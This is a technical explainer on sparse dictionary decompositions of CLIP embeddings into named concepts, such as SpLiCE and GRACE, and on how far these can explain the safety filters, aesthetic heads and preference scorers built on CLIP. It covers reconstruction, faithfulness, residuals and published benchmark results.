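# Sparse dictionary decompositions of CLIP embeddings into named concepts

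## CLIP embeddings, the scorers built on them, and sparse dictionaries

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. The two are trained together so that a photograph's vector lies closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of other captions. Much image-judging software now uses these vectors, called CLIP embeddings. Safety filters use them to detect nudity, curators of training data use them to select the more attractive pictures from a web crawl, and developers of image generators use them to compute rewards.

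An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers, none of which has an obvious meaning on its own, so someone who disputes a score can't look up what produced it. Sparse dictionary methods are meant to make that possible by rewriting the embedding as a short weighted sum of directions, each with a name such as "swimwear" or "black and white". Many scores are simple functions of the embedding, so they can be split into named parts too. Whether the names can be trusted, and whether deleting a part corrects the score, are empirical questions about CLIP and the particular method.

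### Two encoders and one space

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The image encoder is a ResNet or a Vision Transformer, and the text encoder is a Transformer. A linear projection at the end of each encoder maps its output into a shared space, which has 512 dimensions in one of the smaller models and 768 in the larger ViT-L/14. Dividing each vector by its length then puts every embedding on the unit sphere.

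Similarity in this space means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors: cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖). For vectors of length 1 it is simply the dot product x·y. In training, CLIP takes a batch of N pairs (32,768 in the original) and computes the cosine of every image with every text. The training objective, or contrastive loss, treats each image as a multiple-choice question with N captions as the answers. For image embedding xᵢ and its true caption yᵢ the loss is

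−log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ]

and a matching term sets each caption the task of finding its image. The temperature τ is a learned number that ended at 1/100 in CLIP. At that setting, a lead of only 0.01 in cosine multiplies the odds of one caption over another by e, about 2.7. The loss depends on how a true pair compares with the false ones, so the absolute size of a cosine has no fixed meaning.

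CLIP can also classify images without further training, which Radford and colleagues call zero-shot classification. A user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", embeds the resulting texts, and picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2 per cent accuracy this way, matching a ResNet-50 trained on 1.28 million labelled images. Radford and colleagues describe this procedure as a linear classifier whose weights are generated by the text encoder. Each text embedding thus serves as a direction in the image embedding space, and its dot product with an image embedding measures how well the image fits the text. Attempts to name parts of an image embedding with words rely on this.

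The text embedding of an attribute's name is seldom the best direction for that attribute, and it can pick the attribute out poorly even when CLIP's image features encode it. In the same paper, linear classifiers trained on those features with labelled examples, called linear probes, beat the zero-shot classifier by 10 to 25 percentage points on most datasets. Zero-shot CLIP was especially weak at counting objects and recognising traffic signs.

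CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings also lie in separate regions of the sphere. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found this separation in *Mind the Gap* by embedding 5,000 photographs and their captions, and named it the modality gap. The centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart, on a sphere of radius 1. Each group was also narrow. The average cosine was 0.47 between two image embeddings and 0.51 between two text embeddings, whereas vectors spread evenly over the sphere would average zero.

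Researchers disagree about the cause of the gap. Liang and colleagues trace it to the start of training. A deep network with random weights squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone, two networks with different random weights produce different cones, and the contrastive loss then keeps the cones apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulated an ideal setting without the suspected causes and still found a gap at the end of training, which points to the contrastive loss itself as the cause. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including insufficient training and flawed training data, and notes that two attempts to narrow the gap afterwards reported possible losses in performance.

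Whatever its cause, the offset between image and text embeddings has two practical consequences. First, cosines between images and texts fall in a narrow positive band. In the experiments of *ReCAST* (2026), which used such cosines to train image generators, the smallest CLIP cosine between a prompt and its image was 0.26. A cosine therefore cannot be read as the fraction of a concept that is present, and a scorer needs a comparison or a calibrated threshold to use it. Second, a method that reconstructs image embeddings from a dictionary of word embeddings must first correct for the offset, usually by subtracting the mean image embedding from the images and the mean text embedding from the words.

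### From embedding to score

A scorer is a model that maps a CLIP embedding to a number or a verdict. The direction it scores along can come from a stored text, a set of labelled images, or a record of people's choices between pictures.

According to *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, compares each generated image with the text embeddings of 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude" and "sex". The code in Hugging Face's *safety checker* divides these into seventeen ordinary concepts and three for special care, each with its own threshold. For an image embedding z and a concept with text embedding tₖ and threshold θₖ, the filter computes cos(z, tₖ) − θₖ. In Bumblebee's *safety checker*, a port of this code to another programming language, a positive result for any of the seventeen flags the image. A positive result for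 any of the three only lowers the seventeen thresholds by 0.01.

Q16, a widely used detector of offensive images, also takes cosines with vectors in the text space, but its developers optimised those vectors. According to Qu and colleagues, the developers started with the embeddings of two sentences like "This image is positive" and "This image is negative", then adjusted those embeddings to best separate 2,941 images with moral labels. The adjusted vectors no longer correspond to any readable sentence.

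Other developers leave CLIP frozen and train a head, one or more small layers that compute a score from the image embedding. Qu and colleagues include two such classifiers in their benchmark. MultiHeaded has five linear heads, for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images, and was trained on only 800 generated images. The other is the NSFW detector that the data organisation LAION runs over its collections. Its head is a multi-layer perceptron, a stack of layers with non-linear steps in between. Aesthetic predictors are built the same way but trained on ratings of beauty instead of safety labels. The survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) describes the second LAION-Aesthetics Predictor as five layers added to a frozen ViT-L/14. These heads don't receive the prompt, so an image's score doesn't depend on what the user asked for.

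PickScore and HPSv2 take the prompt into account, and their developers changed CLIP itself. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web application in which users typed a prompt and chose between two generated images. With 583,747 such examples they fine-tuned a large CLIP model, CLIP-H. The score of image y for prompt x keeps CLIP's own form,

s(x, y) = E_txt(x) · E_img(y) · T

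where E_txt and E_img are the two encoders and T is CLIP's learned temperature, here as a multiplier. Training turns the two scores of a pair into a predicted probability of choice and penalises its distance from what the user chose. On a test set of 500 examples, with partial credit for ties, PickScore reached 70.5 per cent accuracy. Unmodified CLIP-H reached 60.8, human experts 68.0, and an aesthetic predictor 56.8, the same as random guessing.

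HPSv2 was trained in the same way on more data. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, collected 798,090 choices, mostly on generated images, and retrained the last 20 layers of CLIP's image encoder and the last 11 of its text encoder. On their own test set, accuracy rose from 65.1 per cent for plain CLIP to 83.3 per cent. The score is again a dot product, multiplied by 100. Because retraining changed the image encoder, directions found in ordinary CLIP embeddings may not mean the same thing in the embeddings of PickScore or HPSv2.

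*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes two uses for these scorers. A developer can generate several candidates and keep the one with the highest score, or can use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the generator permanently. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that processes image and prompt together, because they considered CLIP's features too limited for ranking. The older CLIP-based scorers are still in use, however. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses PickScore as a reward alongside a new model trained on about five million votes. Three of the four mainstream scorers that Xu (2026) audited in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* have a CLIP backbone.

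### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse decomposition writes an embedding z as

z = Dw + r

The columns d₁, d₂, … of the dictionary D are concept directions, vectors in the embedding space that are each meant to represent one concept. The entries of w are the coefficients, one per direction, and the residual r is the part of the embedding that the weighted sum leaves out. A dictionary usually has many more directions than the space has dimensions, for instance 15,000 directions in 512 dimensions. Infinitely many coefficient lists can then rebuild the same embedding, so a method needs a rule for choosing among them. That rule is sparsity, which requires nearly all coefficients to be zero, so that perhaps ten or thirty concepts remain for a person to read. Most methods also forbid negative coefficients, because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning.

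The dictionary can be fixed in advance or learned from the data. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, use a fixed dictionary made of the text embeddings of common words and two-word phrases, so only the coefficients have to be computed for each image. Each direction has a name from the start, but anything in the embedding for which the vocabulary has no direction must end up in the residual or be attributed to a neighbouring word. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer, learns its dictionary by training to reconstruct embeddings from a few active hidden units. The learned directions usually fit the data more closely, but someone has to name them afterwards.

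Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, show that dictionaries of human-chosen concepts and dictionaries learned by SAEs both define cones in the embedding space, formed by combining their directions with non-negative coefficients. The methods differ in how they select the cone. A learned dictionary is not guaranteed to be unique, because many dictionaries can reconstruct the same vectors equally well. Small changes in an SAE's size, sparsity or training can lead to quite different directions with a similar error.

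Both approaches rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which has a weaker and a stronger form. Bhalla and colleagues state the weaker form, in which many concepts are approximately linear functions of a model's representations and would therefore be readable with a linear probe. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, state the stronger form, in which the representation itself is a sparse combination of directions from a large stock of concepts. A decomposition needs the stronger form because it is meant to account for the whole vector. The geometry allows for such a large stock. Two random unit vectors in 512 dimensions have a cosine of typical size 1/√512, about 0.04, so a space of that size can hold far more than 512 directions that barely interfere with each other.

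Bhalla and colleagues ran a small test of linearity on CLIP. They placed one image in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right, embedded the composite, and tried to rebuild its embedding as a weighted sum of the embeddings of the two separate images. On ImageNet pictures the best weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average, as the linearity hypothesis predicts. But the rebuilt vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.76 with the real one, which leaves much of the composite's embedding unexplained even though both component images were known. Pairs of joined captions did better, at 0.88.

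### What a decomposition tells about a score

Take a linear head with weight vector v and intercept b. Its score is s = b + v·z. Putting the decomposition in place of z gives

s = b + Σ wᵢ(v·dᵢ) + v·r

Each concept contributes its coefficient times v·dᵢ to the score. The coefficient varies from image to image, but v·dᵢ depends only on the head and the concept's direction. Anyone with access to the head can therefore compute v·dᵢ once for the whole dictionary and list which concepts raise the score and which lower it. If the method subtracted a mean vector beforehand, that vector's product with v is the same for every image and is added to the intercept.

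Several scorers from the preceding pages fit this form, once z has length 1.

| Scorer | v | b | Use of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter, one concept | stored text embedding tₖ | −θₖ | flag if s > 0 for any of the seventeen |
| Q16 | difference of the two optimised text vectors | 0 | the sign of s decides |
| Linear head | trained weights | trained intercept | a score, or a verdict after a cut-off |
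| PickScore, one prompt | prompt embedding times T | 0 | compare images for that prompt |
| HPSv2, one prompt | prompt embedding times 100 | 0 | compare images for that prompt |

Suppose an aesthetic head has intercept b = 4.0 and an image has two active concepts. The first has coefficient 0.6 and v·d₁ = 2.0, so it contributes 1.2. The second has coefficient 0.3 and v·d₂ = −1.0, so it contributes −0.3. The residual term v·r adds 0.5, so the score is 4.0 + 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 5.4. Someone who thinks the first concept should not count can delete it, which lowers the score to 4.2. Editing the listed concepts does not change the residual's 0.5, which belongs to no named concept and makes up more than a third of the 1.4 points by which the original score exceeds the intercept.

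The contributions and the residual term would add up to 5.4 with any dictionary, even one made of random directions, so the correct total is not evidence that the parts are real.

The calculation is approximate in practice because many scorers rescale the embedding to length 1 before use, and deletion changes its length. If d₁ has length 1 and is perpendicular to everything else in the example, removing 0.6 of it shortens the embedding from 1 to 0.8. Rescaling then divides the remaining v·z of 0.2 by 0.8, so the score becomes 4.25 instead of 4.2. The difference is small here, but the rescaling affects every other concept in the list.

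When a head is non-linear, the effect of deleting a concept depends on which other concepts are present, and the effects of two separate deletions need not add up to the effect of deleting both. No single list of v·dᵢ values applies to every image, although for a small edit the head's gradient at a given image can replace v. Several linear layers with no non-linear function between them are equivalent to one linear layer, so a head can have many layers and still be linear. Hard thresholds also add a non-linearity. In the Stable Diffusion filter, for example, deleting a concept may change all seventeen differences without changing the verdict.

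### How much the residual can hide

Reports on decompositions often give the cosine between the original embedding and the rebuilt one. For a scorer, this cosine matters because it determines the length of the residual, the part of the embedding missing from the rebuilt vector. If the embedding has length 1 and the rebuilt vector is scaled to fit it as closely as possible, a cosine of c gives a rebuilt vector of length c and, by Pythagoras, a residual of length √(1 − c²). A cosine of 0.99 leaves a residual of length 0.14. A cosine of 0.70 leaves one of length 0.71, slightly longer than the rebuilt vector. The cosine of 0.76 from the test with two pasted images leaves a residual of length 0.65.

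The term v·r can be as large as the length of v times the length of r. With a weight vector of length 5, a residual of 0.14 can move the score by up to 0.7 in either direction, and a residual of 0.71 by up to 3.6. Shifts of that size matter in practice because, as *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports, LAION released subsets of its images at aesthetic thresholds from 4.5 to 6.5. A residual perpendicular to v does not change the score, but nothing in the fitting of a dictionary makes the residual perpendicular. Reconstruction error weights all directions equally, so minimising it favours the directions along which embeddings vary most. The head's weights come from labels or ratings, and they can be large along a direction that accounts for very little of the embedding's length. The head then depends mostly on the part that the decomposition left out.

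A procedure can also score a fairly high cosine without identifying any concepts. Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.47 between pairs of image embeddings, which implies that the mean embedding has an average cosine of √0.47, or about 0.69, with the individual embeddings. A procedure that returned this mean for every image would therefore score about 0.69 without naming a single concept. Cosines from different studies are comparable only if one knows whether the researchers measured them before or after subtracting the mean.

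### Four senses of faithfulness

A decomposition is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model encodes and uses, however plausible it sounds. Researchers use "faithful" for at least four properties, and a method can have one without the others.

The simplest criterion is reconstruction, meaning that Dw should lie close to z. It is easy to measure, and poor reconstruction suggests that much of the embedding is unexplained. Good reconstruction reveals little about the individual directions because, as Rocchi and colleagues stress, very different dictionaries can achieve it.

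A decomposition can also preserve task behaviour, which one tests by giving the classifier, search engine or scorer the rebuilt vector in place of the original and checking whether the results stay the same. In SpLiCE, Bhalla and colleagues found that their word dictionary kept much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, even though the rebuilt vectors' cosines with the original embeddings were often no better than those from random dictionaries. They attribute this to non-semantic content in the embedding, which a vocabulary of concepts leaves out. In their model of the data, this content includes lighting and camera orientation. A classifier of animals and vehicles can do without these, but an aesthetic scorer may well depend on them, so good results on object classes do not carry over to the scorer, and testing it requires running it on the rebuilt vectors.

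The names also need to be checked. A direction labelled "swimwear" should have a high coefficient on pictures of swimwear and a low one elsewhere, and testing this requires images that people have labelled independently. Automatic measures are a poor substitute, since Rocchi and colleagues cite a finding that even random dictionaries can reach interpretability scores similar to those of trained ones. Fixed dictionaries need the check as much as learned ones do. In SpLiCE, each direction is produced from the word that labels it, but a fitting procedure sets its coefficient on an image and may use it to make up for what another concept left unexplained.

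The last property is causal effect. An ablation sets a coefficient to zero and records how the output changes. It should change the named attribute and little else. With a linear head, before any renormalising, the score falls by exactly wᵢ(v·dᵢ) whatever the direction represents, so a change in the score does not confirm the name. Testing the name requires a comparison from outside the decomposition. For example, if "swimwear" is the right name, the edited embedding of a woman in swimwear on a beach should score about as high as a photograph of the same woman on the same beach in a coat.

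## SpLiCE: writing an image embedding as a short list of words

SpLiCE rebuilds an image embedding from a fixed dictionary of 15,000 words and phrases. It needs no training or labelled images. Bhalla and colleagues ran their main experiments on 512-dimensional embeddings from the ViT-B/32 model of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of the original CLIP. Researchers still used SpLiCE as a baseline in late 2026.

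### From captions to coefficients

The vocabulary comes from the captions of LAION-400M, a web collection of image-text pairs used to train many open CLIP models. Bhalla and colleagues removed captions marked as not safe for work, counted single words and two-word phrases, and pruned the list so that no two entries had embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also dropped any phrase whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average of its two words' embeddings, since the words alone could replace it. From the rest they kept the 10,000 most frequent words and the 5,000 most frequent phrases. Earlier methods used concepts that came from experts or a language model and were suited to one task, whereas a list based on caption frequency isn't tailored to any task and resembles CLIP's own training text.

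To correct for the modality gap, Bhalla and colleagues centre the image embeddings on the mean of MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with human captions, and the word embeddings on the mean of the vocabulary. They then rescale all the results to length 1. Centring lowers the average cosine between two MSCOCO images from about 0.3 to about zero. The centred vector describes how a picture differs from an average MSCOCO photograph. When Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the subtracted image mean, they got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", and concluded that centring removes little except the fact of being a photograph. But if the picture is a drawing or a generated image, whatever separates it from a Flickr photograph must show up in the coefficients or the residual.

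Ideally one would look for the smallest number of words that reaches a chosen cosine with the image. That search is impractical with 15,000 candidates, so SpLiCE solves an easier problem, the non-negative lasso. With z for the centred image embedding and D for the matrix of centred word directions, it minimises

‖Dw − z‖² + 2λ Σᵢ wᵢ, subject to wᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the total weight, which drives most coefficients to exactly zero. A larger λ gives a shorter list. Bhalla and colleagues used penalties of around 0.2 to 0.3 on most datasets, which left 5 to 20 words per image, and they recommend 10 to 30 words in practice. To get back an ordinary CLIP embedding, they add the image mean to Dw and rescale the result to length 1.

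The penalty can distort the ratios between coefficients, which matters when splitting a score among the words. Setting the derivative to zero shows that every word with a non-zero coefficient satisfies dᵢ·(z − Dw) = λ, so the residual still points partly towards each word on the list. Suppose λ is 0.2 and two words at right angles to each other have cosines of 0.4 and 0.3 with the image. Their coefficients are then 0.2 and 0.1, so a ratio of 4 to 3 becomes 2 to 1, and the rest of each concept stays in the residual. Rescaling the rebuilt vector corrects its length but not this ratio. It is therefore better to refit the selected words by ordinary least squares, without the penalty, before dividing a score among them.

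### Why the coefficients cannot be negative

Bhalla and colleagues allow no negative coefficients, even though after centring these could express that an image has less of something, such as colour, than the average photograph. They give two reasons: most concepts have no opposite, and CLIP does not place even true antonyms in opposite directions, so subtracting "bright" is not the same as adding "dark". Opposite directions would have a cosine of −1, but 71 pairs of antonyms from MIT States, a dataset of objects in various conditions, averaged 0.72, and 0.14 after centring. A word and the same word preceded by "not" averaged 0.87, and 0.61 after centring.

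The SpLiCE paper also tested the fit with negative coefficients allowed. The cosine with the original embedding rose slightly, but the lists matched human captions less well, because the negative entries often named things that were not in the picture. However, with only nonnegative coefficients, SpLiCE can represent a lack of colour only if some other word, such as "monochrome", has an embedding that points in that direction. Otherwise the lack ends up in the residual.

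### What the lists contain

Bhalla and colleagues show the concepts with the largest coefficients for six MSCOCO photographs. For a foal lying on a beach next to a horse, the list begins with "wild horses" (0.10), "blackandwhite bw" (0.08) and "mare" (0.07). For an orange with a sad face and a knife stuck in it, the top seven concepts are "vitamin c" (0.10), "oranges" (0.08), "fresh orange" (0.06), "depression", "unhappy", "food background" and "macro shot", with no mention of the knife. For a person with an umbrella, the list includes "red umbrella", although the caption describes the umbrella as orange.

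A fourth photograph shows a statue of a cow under a sign. Its list has "wedding sign" at 0.06, then "cow", "shop logo" and "sweets" at 0.04 each. Bhalla and colleagues report that the list includes text from the sign and infer that CLIP gives text priority over objects. One photograph, with a difference of 0.02 between the first two entries, is weak evidence for such a general claim.

The entries "blackandwhite bw" and "macro shot" are encouraging for a scorer, since judgements of beauty may well depend on colour and distance. But three entries describe the orange, so deleting "oranges" to see how a score changes leaves "fresh orange" and "vitamin c" in place. Across several datasets, most of the listed words were nouns, and the few adjectives and verbs had smaller coefficients. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that a noun can include the meaning of an adjective, as "lemon" covers both "yellow"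 and "fruit". If so, a picture's colour may affect its score through the names of objects.

Averaging the coefficients over many images summarizes a dataset. Bhalla and colleagues did this for CIFAR100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes with 600 images each. "Bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts in the class "woman", while the only clothing among the top fifty concepts in the class "man" was "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". When the researchers looked through the pictures by hand, they found at least 70 women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. A classifier trained on these images could learn to treat swimwear as evidence that a person is a woman.

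Other checks of this kind had mixed results. In a dataset of cars from 1991 to 2012, the average weights of "convertible" and "yellow" largely followed the true shares of convertibles and yellow cars from year to year. "Lilac flowers" appeared among the concepts for monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the pictures did contain purple flowers. However, "doll" was the seventh most common concept for kimonos, although all the pictures showed real people. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in its training captions. A coefficient can reflect what CLIP associates with a picture as well as what the picture shows. Such associations make the list unreliable as a description of the image, but they are still relevant to explaining a scorer built on CLIP, because the scorer receives the same embedding.

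Bhalla and colleagues also ran a user study with twenty ImageNet pictures, all of which the model had classified correctly. Participants rated the six most important concepts from SpLiCE against those from two earlier methods that explain classifiers through concepts. The participants found SpLiCE's words significantly more relevant to the image and more informative. They could judge whether the words were plausible without knowing whether CLIP relied on them.

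### Conditions for an exact decomposition

Bhalla and colleagues also work out when a short list of words could reproduce an embedding exactly. They model an image as generated from two sets of hidden variables, a vector ω of non-negative concept amounts and noise ε for everything non-semantic. Four conditions are enough for exact reproduction, provided that each word stands for a single concept.

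- Each image or text involves only a few concepts, so ω is sparse.
- CLIP's embedding depends on ω and ignores ε.
- The embedding is a linear function of ω.
- The image encoder and the text encoder give the same vector for the same ω.

The proof uses linearity to write the image embedding as a sum of concept vectors weighted by the entries of ω. These vectors are also the concepts' text embeddings because the encoders agree, and few of them appear in the sum because ω is sparse. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that CLIP meets these conditions exactly. The modality gap violates the agreement between encoders, so SpLiCE centres the embeddings to correct for it.

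In the linearity test with pasted pairs of pictures, CIFAR100 and MIT States gave nearly the same weights and cosines as ImageNet. For joined captions, the weights were 0.59 for the first caption and 0.47 for the second, so the order of the text affects the embedding, which would not happen in a plain sum of concepts.

The cosine of 0.76 for the pasted ImageNet pictures needs a baseline, because all image embeddings are somewhat similar. Bhalla and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.3 between images on MSCOCO. If every pair had that cosine, the best weighted sum of two unrelated image embeddings would use weights of 0.23 each and have a cosine of 0.37 with a third. The pasted pictures scored far higher, which supports approximate linearity. But the test combines only two pictures that do not overlap, so it provides little evidence about whether "wet" and "street" add up in the same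 way within one scene.

### High accuracy and poor reconstruction

The main experiment compares four dictionaries of 15,000 directions each: the LAION vocabulary, random directions, one learned from MSCOCO images, and one learned from MSCOCO captions. Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt image embeddings from each dictionary and measured their cosine similarity to the originals and their zero-shot accuracy. The LAION vocabulary gave clearly higher accuracy than the others. On four further datasets, with lists of 20 to 35 words, accuracy was zero to nine points lower than with unmodified CLIP.

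| Dataset | CLIP accuracy | Accuracy from SpLiCE's rebuilt embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| STL10 (10 kinds of object) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| VOC 2007 (objects) | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A rough calculation shows why random directions could often match the word dictionary on cosine similarity. For any vector in 512 dimensions, the best of 15,000 random directions has a cosine of about 0.17 with it, which accounts for 3 per cent of its squared length. Twenty directions chosen in turn, each the best match for what remains, account for nearly half of the squared length, which gives a cosine of roughly 0.7. A vector rebuilt from random directions can therefore be as close to the original as one rebuilt from words, even though only the one made of words supports good classification.

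Bhalla and colleagues explain the missing part as non-semantic. This requires CLIP to encode non-semantic content, contrary to the condition that it ignore ε. Independent evidence confirms that CLIP encodes such content. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the frozen embeddings of 47 image encoders to predict how a picture was taken or processed. With models of CLIP's type, the classifiers could exceed 80 per cent accuracy on the degree of JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing of ImageNet pictures. Guessing would give 17 per cent for compression, which had six levels, and 33 per cent for sharpening and resizing, which had three each.

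CLIP embeddings also contain traces of the camera. Ramos and colleagues covered 95 per cent of each photograph to hide what it showed, and could still identify the manufacturer from the embeddings of every CLIP-type encoder more than 20 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. With whole photographs, 70 per cent of an image's ten nearest neighbours in one large CLIP model's embedding space came from the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone). For encoders trained without text, the figure was at most 58 per cent. These traces could also improve or worsen object recognition, depending on whether pictures of the same object had been processed in the same way.

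None of this shows that SpLiCE's residual consists of such traces, and some of the residual is certainly semantic. When Bhalla and colleagues added the ImageNet class names to the vocabulary, accuracy on ImageNet rose considerably, so the original vocabulary had been missing information about the objects themselves. One could settle the question by training the classifiers of Ramos and colleagues once on the residuals and once on the rebuilt vectors, then comparing their accuracy.

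Zero-shot accuracy is also a lenient measure of what the fit preserves. The classifier takes dot products with text embeddings, and SpLiCE builds its vectors from text embeddings, so the fit favours the directions that this classifier uses. The Stable Diffusion filter also scores along text embeddings, so it might still work reasonably well on the rebuilt vectors, but a head trained on ratings can have its largest weights in other directions. Bhalla and colleagues also tested trained classifiers. On CIFAR100, a linear probe fell only from 0.97 on CLIP embeddings to 0.96 on vectors rebuilt from three words. On MIT States, the results stayed between 0.882 and 0.884 whether the lists held four words or 27. Because these results barely changed with list length, they are weak evidence about what the missing words would have contributed.

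If a scorer depends on the residual, the residual matters even if it is called non-semantic. Sharpness and compression damage are sensible reasons to rate a photograph higher or lower, and an aesthetic head trained on people's ratings could easily learn to use them. The type of camera is harder to justify as a reason, and the list of words would not reveal that a scorer used it.

### Concepts without a word

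A fixed vocabulary has no entry for a concept that takes three words to name. Many ImageNet classes are species and breeds of this kind, such as "red-breasted merganser" and "American Staffordshire terrier". SpLiCE approximates them by combining neighbouring entries. For example, it represents curly-coated retrievers as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". This describes the breed well, but a less suitable set of neighbours would give a wrong name.

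Rare words, visual patterns that people have no term for, and concepts that appeared mainly in captions removed as unsafe can also be missing from the dictionary. A word's absence from the list is informative only if the dictionary contains that word. Users can add entries, but they have to know in advance what to look for.

The source of the vocabulary can make little difference for ordinary objects. On CIFAR100, 10,000 words from MSCOCO captions gave almost the same accuracy and cosine similarity as 10,000 from LAION. Halving the vocabulary lowered the accuracy but not the cosine similarity. A concept list from earlier work, generated by a language model, did markedly worse on both.

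Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, prove a lower bound on the reconstruction error of any fixed vocabulary. Suppose the embeddings are combinations of some true concept directions, and the best combinations of word directions miss those by at least δ. Then the total error is at least σδ, where σ measures how much the images vary along the weakest of the true concepts. For SpLiCE, δ and the bound are probably zero, because the theorem allows negative coefficients and any number of words, and 15,000 word vectors can probably produce every direction in a space of 512 dimensions. In practice, SpLiCE is limited by the requirement that its coefficients be few and non-negative, which the theorem does not cover.

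Zhao and colleagues also offer an alternative, which computes the main directions of variation in a set of image embeddings and rotates them so that each image loads strongly on only a few. On ImageNet, its reconstructions had much higher cosine similarity to the original embeddings than SpLiCE's did for comparable numbers of concepts. Part of this advantage is expected, because the procedure that finds the directions minimises reconstruction error. Unlike SpLiCE's words, the directions also still have to be named by someone.

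### GRACE: one mapping for all images

Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues replied more directly in November 2026, in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*. They object that SpLiCE fits each image separately, so nothing connects the words chosen for similar images, and the fit can use any word that happens to reduce the error. They also consider exact reconstruction the wrong target, because image and text embeddings have different geometries that subtracting a mean does not reconcile.

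Their method, GRACE, learns a single mapping from embeddings to concept weights. It starts from the cosine between the image and every word in the vocabulary. A small network looks at the image embedding and multiplies each cosine by a factor between 0 and 1, which is meant to suppress redundant synonyms. A softmax then turns the results into positive weights wⱼ that add up to 1. With cⱼ for the text embedding of word j, the rebuilt embedding is

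z̃ = Q Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ

where Q is a learned rotation, the same for every image. It moves the word directions towards the image region without changing the angles between them.

The training objective concerns relations between images. One term requires each rebuilt embedding to lie closer to its own original than to the other originals in the batch. Another, the isometry term, penalises

Σᵢⱼ [cos(z̃ᵢ, z̃ⱼ) − cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)]²

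so that two pictures stay as similar after reconstruction as they were before. A third term favours sparse weights. The last pulls the weights of images in the same category together and pushes those of different categories apart, which means that GRACE uses category labels in training. For its image version these are the ImageNet classes.

Peirone and colleagues compared the methods on images with CLIP ViT-B/32 and on video with Perception Encoder, a newer model of the same kind. They measured faithfulness by how well the rebuilt embeddings preserve the predictions made from the originals.

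| Test | Original model | SpLiCE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 61.9 | 42.9 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet, faithfulness (%) | – | 51.3 | 60.2 |
| Flickr30k, right caption ranked first (%) | 67.2 | 36.4 | 48.5 |
| Charades-Ego, recognising actions (mean average precision) | 31.3 | 26.9 | 26.0 |
| ConVisBench, correlation with human judgements of video similarity (×100) | 51.7 | 50.9 | 56.3 |

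SpLiCE lost 19 points on ImageNet, and the proportion of pictures for which it ranked the right caption first fell by almost half. Short lists of words may be enough to tell ten or a hundred broad classes apart, but they lose many finer distinctions.

GRACE leads partly because it was trained on ImageNet images and labels and took its vocabulary from captions of ImageNet pictures. With SpLiCE's LAION vocabulary instead, its ImageNet accuracy was almost unchanged, at 47.4 per cent. The vocabulary mattered more on Flowers102, a set of flower species that neither method was fitted to. Faithfulness there was 41.8 per cent for GRACE with its own vocabulary, 31.9 per cent for GRACE with LAION's and 26.1 per cent for SpLiCE, so most of GRACE's lead on Flowers102 came from its vocabulary.

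The comparison also included EXPLAIN-R, introduced in *Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model*, which trains a substitute embedding made of concepts that an external captioning program finds in the picture. When Peirone and colleagues replaced the captions with CLIP's own cosines, EXPLAIN-R's faithfulness on ImageNet rose from 50.2 to 67.7 per cent, above GRACE's 60.2. Learning one mapping for all images therefore seems to help, but GRACE's objective is not the only way to get that benefit.

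SpLiCE's coefficients still carried more information than GRACE's. A classifier given only the coefficients recognised the activity in a video, such as cooking or sport, with a mean average precision of 86.1 for SpLiCE and 73.3 for GRACE. But SpLiCE used 633 concepts and GRACE used only 28, which makes GRACE's weights easier to read.

Peirone and colleagues also deleted the highest-weighted concept from pairs of similar videos. The similarity score fell sharply with SpLiCE but barely changed with GRACE, which they count as robustness in GRACE. The same result could be a problem for someone who wants to correct a scorer by deleting a concept, because related words may still carry the information they wanted to remove.

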